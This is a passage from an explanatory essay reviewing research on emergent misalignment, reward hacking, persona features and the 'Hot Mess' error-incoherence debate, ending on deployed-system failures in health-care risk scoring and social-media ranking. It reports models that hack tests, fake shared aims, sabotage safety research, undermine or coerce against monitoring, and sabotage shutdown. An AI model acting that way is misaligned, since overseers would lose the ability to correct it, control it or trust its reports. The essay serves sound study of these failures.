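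The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored or how to make money quickly. Some answers said that AI should rule over people, and others gave dangerous or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

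The 20% figure depends on how the researchers measured misalignment. They asked the model eight questions many times, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. They discarded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee objected that the rate dropped on a second set of 48 questions, which had been fixed in advance. The researchers replied that the exact rate mattered less than the existence of the effect. That is reasonable, but it means that the 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

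Two of their controls rule out simple explanations. Models trained to answer the same requests with secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself cause the effect. The effect also did not come from losing the habit of refusing. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they didn't volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did volunteer such answers, and it usually still refused openly harmful requests.

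### The same code for a class

In the third control, the assistant gave the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Models trained on these examples answered the unrelated questions normally.

Both models were trained to produce the same code. If something in the code itself had caused the misconduct, such as its vocabulary or technical content, both models should have shown it. The two cases differed in what the code suggested about its writer. An assistant that puts a security flaw in a user's program without saying so is either incompetent or malicious, while one that gives a teacher a flawed example has done what the teacher asked. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning causes the wider change. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow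 tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they call this the current best explanation and add that it would fit the larger effect in stronger models, because inferring a motive from code is a fairly advanced skill.

The intention in question is the one the examples imply the assistant has, not the creators' own, since the experimenters wanted a model that wrote flawed code in both cases. A network can respond to that implication without intending anything itself.

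The referee's more modest reading, in the *Peer Review File*, was that the classroom requests might act as strong, benign cues that override the generalisation, without the model perceiving anyone's intent. In reply, the researchers pointed to later work in which subtly bad advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously bad advice. That result makes it unlikely that the model reacts only to alarming words, but it doesn't rule out the referee's reading.

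A later experiment gives that reading some support. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in text that resembled the training requests and said the user was preparing class materials for a legitimate purpose, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping, so the wrapping alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

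For GPT-4.1, at least, the classroom request seems to have confined some of the misconduct to settings that resemble training. If the request had fully explained the flawed code, there should have been no bad disposition left to trigger. The control still shows that the meaning of a task can greatly affect what a model learns from it, but it is too strong to say that the misalignment disappeared in every model.

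Other training sets contain no harmful acts. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers, then deleted the instruction from the training data. The sequences often included numbers with grim associations. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on them, most strongly when the test questions copied the format of the training data. Numbers that the model produced without the instruction, or under an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect. Anders Woodruff reported in 2025 that training a model to express unpopular tastes can also produce emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the examples, a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

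### Reward hacking in Anthropic's own training

The insecure-code model learned by imitating examples that researchers had chosen because they were bad. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported a similar effect from the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses to train its products. The model practised on coding tasks whose tests it could pass without solving the problem, and its instructions included hints about how to do this. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack these tests went on to pretend to share their trainers' aims, sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and try to undermine oversight.

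The researchers then told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked, but Jose and Stastny report that it did not develop the broader misconduct, and that this was the most reliable remedy in the study. Dubiński and colleagues describe the same result more cautiously, as a substantial reduction in the broader misconduct.

This technique, called inoculation prompting, works on the same principle as the classroom request. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested an extreme version on imitation learning. The training prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, and the researchers removed this description for testing. The prompt almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three data sets, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. Presumably, the prompt already accounted for the bad answers, so training changed the model's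 ordinary behaviour less.

Jose and Stastny independently repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. In one condition, the researchers added "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the model's instructions. In another, they closed the loopholes.

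| Loopholes in the tests | Hacking called acceptable | Learned to hack | Broader misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | Yes | Rose clearly |
| Open | Yes | Yes | About the same as in models that never hacked |
| Closed | No | No | Did not rise |

The measure of broader misconduct was an average of ten scores. Eight came from staged conversations in which another model looked for bad behaviour. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could coerce someone to stop a monitoring system, or falsely accuse a colleague in order to expand its own role. In the first condition, misconduct rose during training at about the time the model learned to hack, and there was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

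Not everyone has reproduced these results. Satvik Golechha and others reported in 2026 that telling models that hacking was acceptable brought no measurable benefit in the models they tested. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to cheat on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment on their main test, though the model did deceive people and sabotage oversight more often. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because that test counted only malicious intent towards humans and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

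Permission can also hide misconduct instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about an evil assistant, then tested it with harmless prompts, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking. Misaligned answers returned, and they described the model as conditionally misaligned. The same prompts did not produce misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

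Reinforcement learning may be less prone to causing broad misalignment, because the model learns from its own outputs instead of someone else's. To imitate that difference, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. After training on another model's wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time under the same prompt. After training on its own wrong answers, it did so about 12% of the time, and never under prompts that only resembled the training prompt. The benefit was large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but absent for Qwen3-32B.

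Developers' training data often contains a few bad examples among many good ones, and the resulting misalignment can go unnoticed if they test only with ordinary questions. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code looked aligned on the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in the coding examples, 22% of its answers were misaligned.

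### Which character the model plays

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment starts with pre-training. To predict the text of novels, speeches and arguments on web forums, a network has to predict what many sorts of people would say. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the network learns to simulate these characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They work at Anthropic and don't claim to have originated the idea.

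On this account, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. One can predict what a model will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious person in general. If the stranger asked for the flaws, writing them is evidence only of helpfulness. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

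The account also covers cases that don't involve malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century and might give that answer, although no rule about birds implies it.

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then *steered* the model with each one, adding it to the model's activity while the model ran, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

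The "toxic persona" feature, which had the strongest effect, responds to text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, while subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. This would make sense if training shifts the model towards a character who fits the data, because a person who gives terrible advice may be joking. Models trained on obviously bad advice did give more absurd or satirical answers than models trained on subtly bad advice.

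Wang and colleagues propose that in pre-training the model learned a character who gives bad advice. On their account, making that character more active lowers the loss, because it raises the probability of every bad answer in the new training set, but it also brings out the character's other traits.

Reinforcement learning provides further evidence for this because, unlike fine-tuning on malicious answers, it gives the model no examples to copy. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in fields such as health and car maintenance, and it too became broadly misaligned. Since a reward score carries so little information, the wider misconduct probably drew on something the model had already learned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as another character, such as a "bad boy".

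In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Another of Jose and Stastny's results is hard to reconcile with this account. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. Learning to hack then made these models more misaligned than ones that had never seen the documents. On this account, it should have done little harm if hacking no longer implied bad character.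 But when the documents linked hacking to particular ethical opinions, models that learned to hack did adopt those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. If so, a model's stated view of an act is a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. The network might only be simulating the assistant, or it might have aims of its own and play the assistant to serve them. Emergent misalignment doesn't help decide between these two possibilities, since a change of character would look much the same in either case.

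### Rival explanations and weaker replications

Narrow training may change conduct broadly in some models partly by stripping away their earlier safety training, but this can't be the whole explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) says in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes" safety alignment, and the *Nature* referee suggested something similar. But Wang and colleagues found the effect just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had only been through pre-training, though this evidence is weaker. That model answered every question with code, so they had to present the questions as parts of a web program, where a malicious answer is hard to tell apart from insecure code.

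Li and colleagues pose a more serious challenge. They trained six open models on data sets known to produce emergent misalignment, then tested them on 822 questions from real conversations with chatbots. Before training, they measured how close the model's internal activity on each question was to its activity on the training requests. The closer a question was, the more harmful the trained model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models merely instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, not a switch to an evil character.

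Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. The misconduct may not always have the same internal cause. Removing the pattern associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. When the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code was removed instead, the rate rose to 15.3%.

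These results count strongly against the idea that a model takes on one evil character and plays it everywhere. They fit well with the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. A test question's distance from the training data helps to predict where a model will misbehave, but it can't explain why the misconduct arises. The secure and insecure data sets contain the same requests, so every test question is equally far from both, yet only the insecure code produces the effect. The explanation still has to come from what the training answers convey. A supporter of the character account could plausibly say that the model plays different characters in different settings, but if the account allows a new character for every prompt, it will no longer predict much.

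*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about the measurements. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice. They then seemed to cure the model with just 40 examples of safe advice, and it resisted further bad training. Wang and colleagues had similarly nearly eliminated misaligned answers with 120 examples of secure code. But the safe answers in Rao and colleagues' data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

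*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared 8 open models and 13 training sets. It found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, and that the rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold. Most studies use the original eight questions or close variants, and their scores can fail to distinguish a loss of ability from bad intent. Many groups have produced emergent misalignment in many models, so its existence is well established, but comparisons of its size between studies are much less reliable.

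### Was optimisation the source?

Gradient descent ran in every condition, whether the training data was secure code, insecure code, or the same insecure code presented as being for a class, so it can't explain why the results differed. It may still be necessary for misalignment, as oxygen is for fire. The classroom control therefore counts against optimisation as a *sufficient* explanation of misalignment, but doesn't rule it out as one of the causes.

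Steering comes closer to testing whether optimisation is necessary. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o, they changed no weights and set no new objective, and the model still gave misaligned answers. Once a model can represent such a character, it needs no further training to act like one. The model did learn to represent the character through optimisation, in pre-training. But pre-training also taught it to represent kind and honest characters, so optimisation in that sense explains very little about why a model becomes misaligned.

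The objective rewarded insecure code, which nobody wants, and that flaw explains why the model writes it. The flaw doesn't explain the model's unwanted answers on other subjects, such as boredom or money, if the test is whether they scored higher than the wanted ones. The training loss covered only replies to coding requests, so it gave those answers no score, and a model that wrote insecure code but behaved well everywhere else could have satisfied the objective too.

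Training may nevertheless favour the broad change over the narrow one. Anna Soligo and others argued in 2026 that it is easier to make a model broadly misaligned than to make it misbehave on only one task. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about their work, reports that the broad solution also reached a lower loss. If that is right, gradient descent helps spread the misconduct, because becoming a generally bad character is an efficient way to predict bad answers. Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism with the same implication. This role for optimisation differs from the one in the theorems about proxies, where harm comes from pushing a score too far. By contrast, when Betley and colleagues kept training on the same insecure code after the first pass through the data, the model's tendency to choose misaligned answers levelled off.

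There is even less evidence that the trained model was optimising for anything. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers say that its misconduct doesn't seem directed at a goal. For example, it made no important difference whether they told the model it would gain or lose points. The models that learned to hack tests are harder to judge. Undermining a monitoring system looks like pursuing an aim, but a model playing a scheming character would do the same.

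The reinforcement learning experiments support the optimisation view more. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes, neither the hacking nor the broader misconduct appeared, so the flawed reward was part of the cause in that setting. It was not sufficient, because models that had permission to hack exploited the same flaw just as thoroughly but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that never hacked. When developers know about a loophole, closing it is the better remedy because it prevents the hacking as well as the broader misconduct. Developers can give permission without finding the loophole first, but the model will keep using it.

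## Whether errors look like a wrong goal or like noise

A model trained on insecure code may give a misaligned answer once and ordinary answers the rest of the time when asked the same question repeatedly. This would be odd for a machine with a goal of its own. The theorems about proxies describe a machine that pursues the same goal in everything it does, and many researchers expect AI systems to become more like that as they become more capable. If they are right, advanced systems that fail should produce the same wrong result on every attempt; otherwise, more failures should look like noise, which counts as misalignment only under the broader definitions.

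### The coherence argument

The usual reason for expecting capable systems to pursue one goal is that inconsistent choices are wasteful, as they are for the victim of a money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) applies this to a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving lives. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves 100 lives, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. An administrator who pays for the transplant and refuses the training could have saved 99 more lives and kept $990,000. To avoid waste, the administrator must choose as if each life had the same price. At $500,000 a life, for example, the hospital would pay for the training and the dialysis machine but not the transplant.

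According to *There are no coherence theorems*, no theorem proves that an agent that can't be described as maximising the average value of some utility function is liable to choose a strategy when a better one, by its own standards, was available. People apply this supposed result to AI by arguing that sufficiently advanced AI will not make such choices, so it will be possible to describe it as a maximiser. Thornley's rule for agents with gaps in their rankings is one way to avoid exploitation without a utility function.

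Rohin Shah raised a different objection in 2018, arguing that the conclusion is true but empty. Any system perfectly maximises a score that gives 1 to whatever it would do in each possible situation and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that only twitches counts as a maximiser, though nobody would fear that it might seize resources to twitch more. The theorems therefore can't show that an intelligent system will care about outcomes in the world. Shah accepted that there may be other reasons to expect this, such as people wanting to build systems with goals, but those are claims about people and training and need separate evidence.

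Grace (2021) answered in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments still give a reason to expect pressure in that direction. Developers apply some of this pressure themselves. If they reward an agent for finishing long tasks, an agent that keeps undoing its own work will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. One can try to measure how far this has gone in real systems.

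### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and compared the errors. They borrowed a standard result from statistics, which splits the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Statisticians usually apply the formula to many models trained separately, but Hägele and colleagues applied it to repeated attempts by one model. They call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*:

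error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a set of questions, the measure is the total variance divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the errors are entirely consistent, and 1 means they cancel out on average.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0.

| What the system answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
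| 1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 three times in four, otherwise −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 nine times in ten, otherwise 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The first three systems each have an average squared error of 1 and differ only in how their errors are distributed. The fourth has an average squared error a tenth of that, and its error-incoherence is high even though it only ever makes one mistake.

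The main experiments, from the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software faults for an agent to repair, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula based on KL divergence, and other versions gave similar results. For software, they checked which automatic tests each repair passed. Failing the same test every time adds to the bias, while failing a different test each time adds mostly to the variance.

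When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. This example was chosen because it was one of the most variable in the set.

### Longer reasoning, noisier errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much a model wrote while reasoning about them, or by how many actions an agent took. The clearest finding is that, in every group of tasks, error-incoherence was higher for questions with longer reasoning or more actions.

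Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that larger budgets leave more room for the model to correct its mistakes.

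The comparison within questions is a sensible control, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning makes a model erratic. One critic of the paper pointed out that a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions, and any model might show it. Indecision could also cause the longer reasoning, since a model undecided between two answers may write more before choosing one.

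For agents, another possible explanation is that instructions from the start of a task lose their influence as the text gets longer. An agent might start out knowing that it shouldn't touch a customer's database, then act several hours later as if nobody had told it. Researchers could test this by repeating the instruction just before the decision and checking whether the errors disappear. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

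### Larger models

If capable systems behave more like maximisers of one goal, error-incoherence should fall as models grow. Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving general knowledge questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Both bias and variance were lower in the larger models. On easy questions variance shrank faster than bias, so error-incoherence fell. On the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

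The abstract stresses the "several settings" in which larger models were more incoherent. RobertM, in the forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), considers this selective. By his reading, coherence rose with size or stayed the same in most of the experiments. Gemma 3's error-incoherence, for instance, fell on four of the five groups of general knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest. David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, replied that the relationship was unclear, and RobertM toned down his summary. Johnston's description seems right, because the results don't support a general rule that smarter models make noisier errors, and they also give little support to the expectation that the noise will disappear with size.

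Error-incoherence also clearly rose in an artificial setting. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl, and recorded 20,000 of its paths. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each next step, then had the networks generate their own paths from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

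RobertM objects that the small networks never had a wrong objective and stalled only because they were too weak to follow the path. He is right that the formula can't distinguish a lack of ability from a wrong objective, since both produce bias. Johnston answered that the order of learning is still some evidence, because a network might have become a good optimiser first and found the right target later. But every path in the training data led to the same correct target, so the networks had no other goal to learn, and the experiment can't show much about how often training instils a wrong one. Its "variance" also differs from that in the other experiments. The networks always chose their most likely output, so the scatter came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

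The paper also counts an earlier survey as evidence. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal could explain their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. These rankings are the opinions of eleven people about very different kinds of things. As RobertM notes, the result also suggests that coherence in this sense has little to do with how much harm something can do. For example, humans are far more dangerous to other species than worms are, even though humans may be less coherent.

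### Averaging the noise away

Averaging several answers reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each of a set of difficult science questions 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected in theory, and bias stayed the same. For a model with a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8, averaging eight answers would reduce the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to about 0.33.

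Averaging works for a quiz, but an agent that has deleted a database can't undo the deletion by averaging. Variance also tends to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. The researchers expect other forms of error correction to help as averaging does, but they tested only averaging and larger reasoning budgets.

### A forecast of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect noise. A language model is a dynamical system, which means its state changes step by step according to a rule. Each piece of text it produces depends on the text before it, and nothing in that process directs it toward a goal. Developers have to train it both to act as an optimiser and to have the goals they intend. Hägele and colleagues see no reason to assume that the first will be easier than the second. They add that the dynamical systems that optimise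 a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random would have zero probability of being one.

From this and their measurements, Hägele and colleagues forecast that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their blog post about the paper, they give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

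The measure-zero argument would also count against abilities that language models already have. RobertM quotes a reply from the chatbot Claude, which points out that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Training can produce such systems because it isn't a random draw. The researchers accept this and say they meant only that every useful property takes work. But that weaker claim gives no reason to expect efforts to build optimisers to fail, and AI companies are putting a great deal of effort into systems that can carry out long tasks.

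The forecast is also narrower than it sounds. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two gaps that closely match inner and outer alignment. They believe the outer gap, between the training objective and what the developers intended, was negligible in their tasks, which had correct answers. They worry that if objectives are flawed, this gap will come to dominate, because more capable models should have less variance and a smaller inner gap. They therefore conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important. Critics attacked the study for playing down the danger of wrong goals, but it doesn't count against the optimisation view's main concern and gives a reason to take it more seriously.

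### The dispute over the word

Much of the criticism was about the name "incoherence", which the original version of the paper used for its measure. In ordinary English, the word suggests a system too muddled to be dangerous. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it is extremely "incoherent", yet it is hardly ever wrong. A broken program that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent by this measure. The ratio describes the mix of errors a system makes, but not how many it makes or how serious they are.

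One of the researchers conceded in the discussion that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they had studied. They had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. In the same comment, the researcher accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the measure as having an "inconsistent relationship" with intelligence. The researchers stood by their finding about length.

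### Consistent errors without a goal, and the reverse

Johnston gave the best argument that the ratio nevertheless bears on goals. A system that is very good at planning but has the wrong objective will usually know which action serves that objective best and will take it every time, so its failures will be consistent. A system that picked a new objective at random each day would keep undoing its own work and achieve little. If capable systems mostly fail in scattered ways, that is some evidence that they are not skilful planners with a wrong goal.

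An error-incoherence near 0 is only weak evidence that the trained system is optimising, because a system can make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. The CoinRun agent's errors were consistent, but it may have had only a habit of running right.

An error-incoherence near 1 also doesn't show that a system isn't pursuing a goal. If 1 stands for sabotage, the fourth system in the table of toy cases works honestly on nine jobs in ten and sabotages the other, always for the same purpose and in the same way. Its error-incoherence is 0.9. If it becomes more cautious and sabotages one job in a hundred, the figure rises to 0.99. If a system behaves well whenever it is tested, the measurement would include only its honest mistakes. In some situations the best strategy is random. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a machine that did so in pursuit of a fixed goal would look erratic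 to anyone who counted its moves.

An engineer can use the measure to judge whether repeating a task and averaging the results is likely to help. To learn why the errors occur, researchers have to change something, such as the reward, the training examples or the wording of the question, and see whether the errors change with it.

### Later measurements

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency gave the opposite trend with model size. Part of the reason is that when a model's most common answer is right, the formula used in *The Hot Mess of AI* assigns nearly all of the model's error to variance, even if every wrong answer is the same.

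They also argue that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model is indifferent between the options. As an example of ambiguity, models in one earlier experiment were told to allow themselves to be shut down but often sabotaged the shutdown to finish their work. Most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority. As an example of indifference, researchers who made models choose which country's citizens to save found apparent preferences between nations, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Ambiguity or indifference could explain some of the variation that Hägele and colleagues found in answers to safety questions.

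Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They put each one to a model 20 times, and another model grouped the replies into positions, such that no single agent could sincerely hold two of them at once. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent.

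Other evidence suggests that many errors persist across repeated attempts. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, looked at questions where a model's most common answer over 20 attempts was wrong. The wrong attempts tended to give the same answer, often unanimously, and this agreement was greater in larger models and in those built for reasoning. In another test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first answered without reasoning and then worked through the question at length. On a set of story-based puzzles, when its first answer was wrong, it gave the same answer again 62% of the time. When a model repeats a mistake in this way, sampling more answers and choosing the most common one won't correct it.

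This doesn't contradict the finding about length, because the two studies used different mixes of questions. Shen and Yao selected questions on which the majority was wrong, where bias is bound to be large, while Hägele and colleagues pooled these with questions that a model usually gets right. The proportion of each kind will vary between tests. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) also found a mixture across 23 combinations of model and test. It classified 14 as cases where the reasoning settled early on a wrong path, although the evidence for this was statistically weak in most of them, and 9 as cases where uncertainty persisted throughout. The length of the reasoning did not differ systematically between the two groups.

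The least consistent models in Graham and colleagues' tests were ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned through narrow training. When they asked a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code who it was, its 20 replies split into five incompatible identities. Asked how it differed from a standard assistant, it once mentioned that it could generate malware, which fits its training, and another time replied that it specialised in romantic stories. Training also lowered this model's score on a school mathematics test by 16 percentage points, so some of the inconsistency may be due to general damage. Researchers usually study such models by counting their misaligned answers, which doesn't distinguish a model with one settled bad aim from a model that plays a different character each time.

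## What deployed systems show

Researchers deliberately misaligned some of the models in these experiments and chose the tests that exposed misalignment in others. The next four systems failed without anyone intending it, and their failures harmed outsiders. In real cases, the effects of the objective, the training and the company's decisions are hard to separate, so it matters who identified the cause and how.

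### Health costs in place of health

Many American health systems give extra help to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to find them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a widely used algorithm of this kind that affected millions of people. They compared its risk scores with the health histories of almost 50,000 patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

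The scores guided enrolment in the programme. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the software automatically identified patients in the 97th percentile or above for a place and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th as possible candidates, depending on their doctors' opinions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, so they had to be considerably sicker to get the same priority.

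The problem arose because the software's target was how much each patient would cost, not how ill they would be. Black patients in the United States cost less than equally ill white patients because they have less access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A perfect prediction of cost ranks the first person higher, although both need the same help. HealthExec points out that software that predicts costs accurately will therefore reproduce some of the racial difference, even if, like this algorithm, it doesn't use race as an input.

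To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced patients above the threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would have gone to different people.

The researchers then tried relabelling, which means training the software to predict something else. They judged each new target by how much it reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score. In tests with the manufacturer, a target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%.

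This case is strong evidence for one part of the optimisation view. Ranking a healthier white patient above a sicker Black patient was correct by the objective's standard whenever the white patient would cost more, and changing the objective removed most of the bias. But the case doesn't show that harm grows with optimisation pressure. The software made a prediction and a health system acted on it, so nothing was searching for ways to raise a score. A less accurate prediction of cost might have been more or less biased, and a perfectly accurate one would still have been unfair.

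It is less clear how far the software departed from its creators' intentions. HealthExec calls the bias unintentional, which seems right about race. But these programmes are meant to save money as well as improve health, which gives health systems good reason to look for expensive patients. Some buyers may therefore have cared about cost itself, and not just as a poor stand-in for need, though the patients who missed out had the same grounds for complaint either way.

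### An angrier timeline

Social media companies have a more obvious reason to choose a target that differs from what people need. They earn most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains, so they want users to see and click on as many advertisements as possible. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or spend at least two minutes on it.

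Critics had long suspected that this sort of ranking promotes anger. Many earlier studies could not separate the ranking's effect from users' own choices, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, designed an audit that could separate the two. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever results look best afterwards. *PNAS Nexus* published the audit in 2025.

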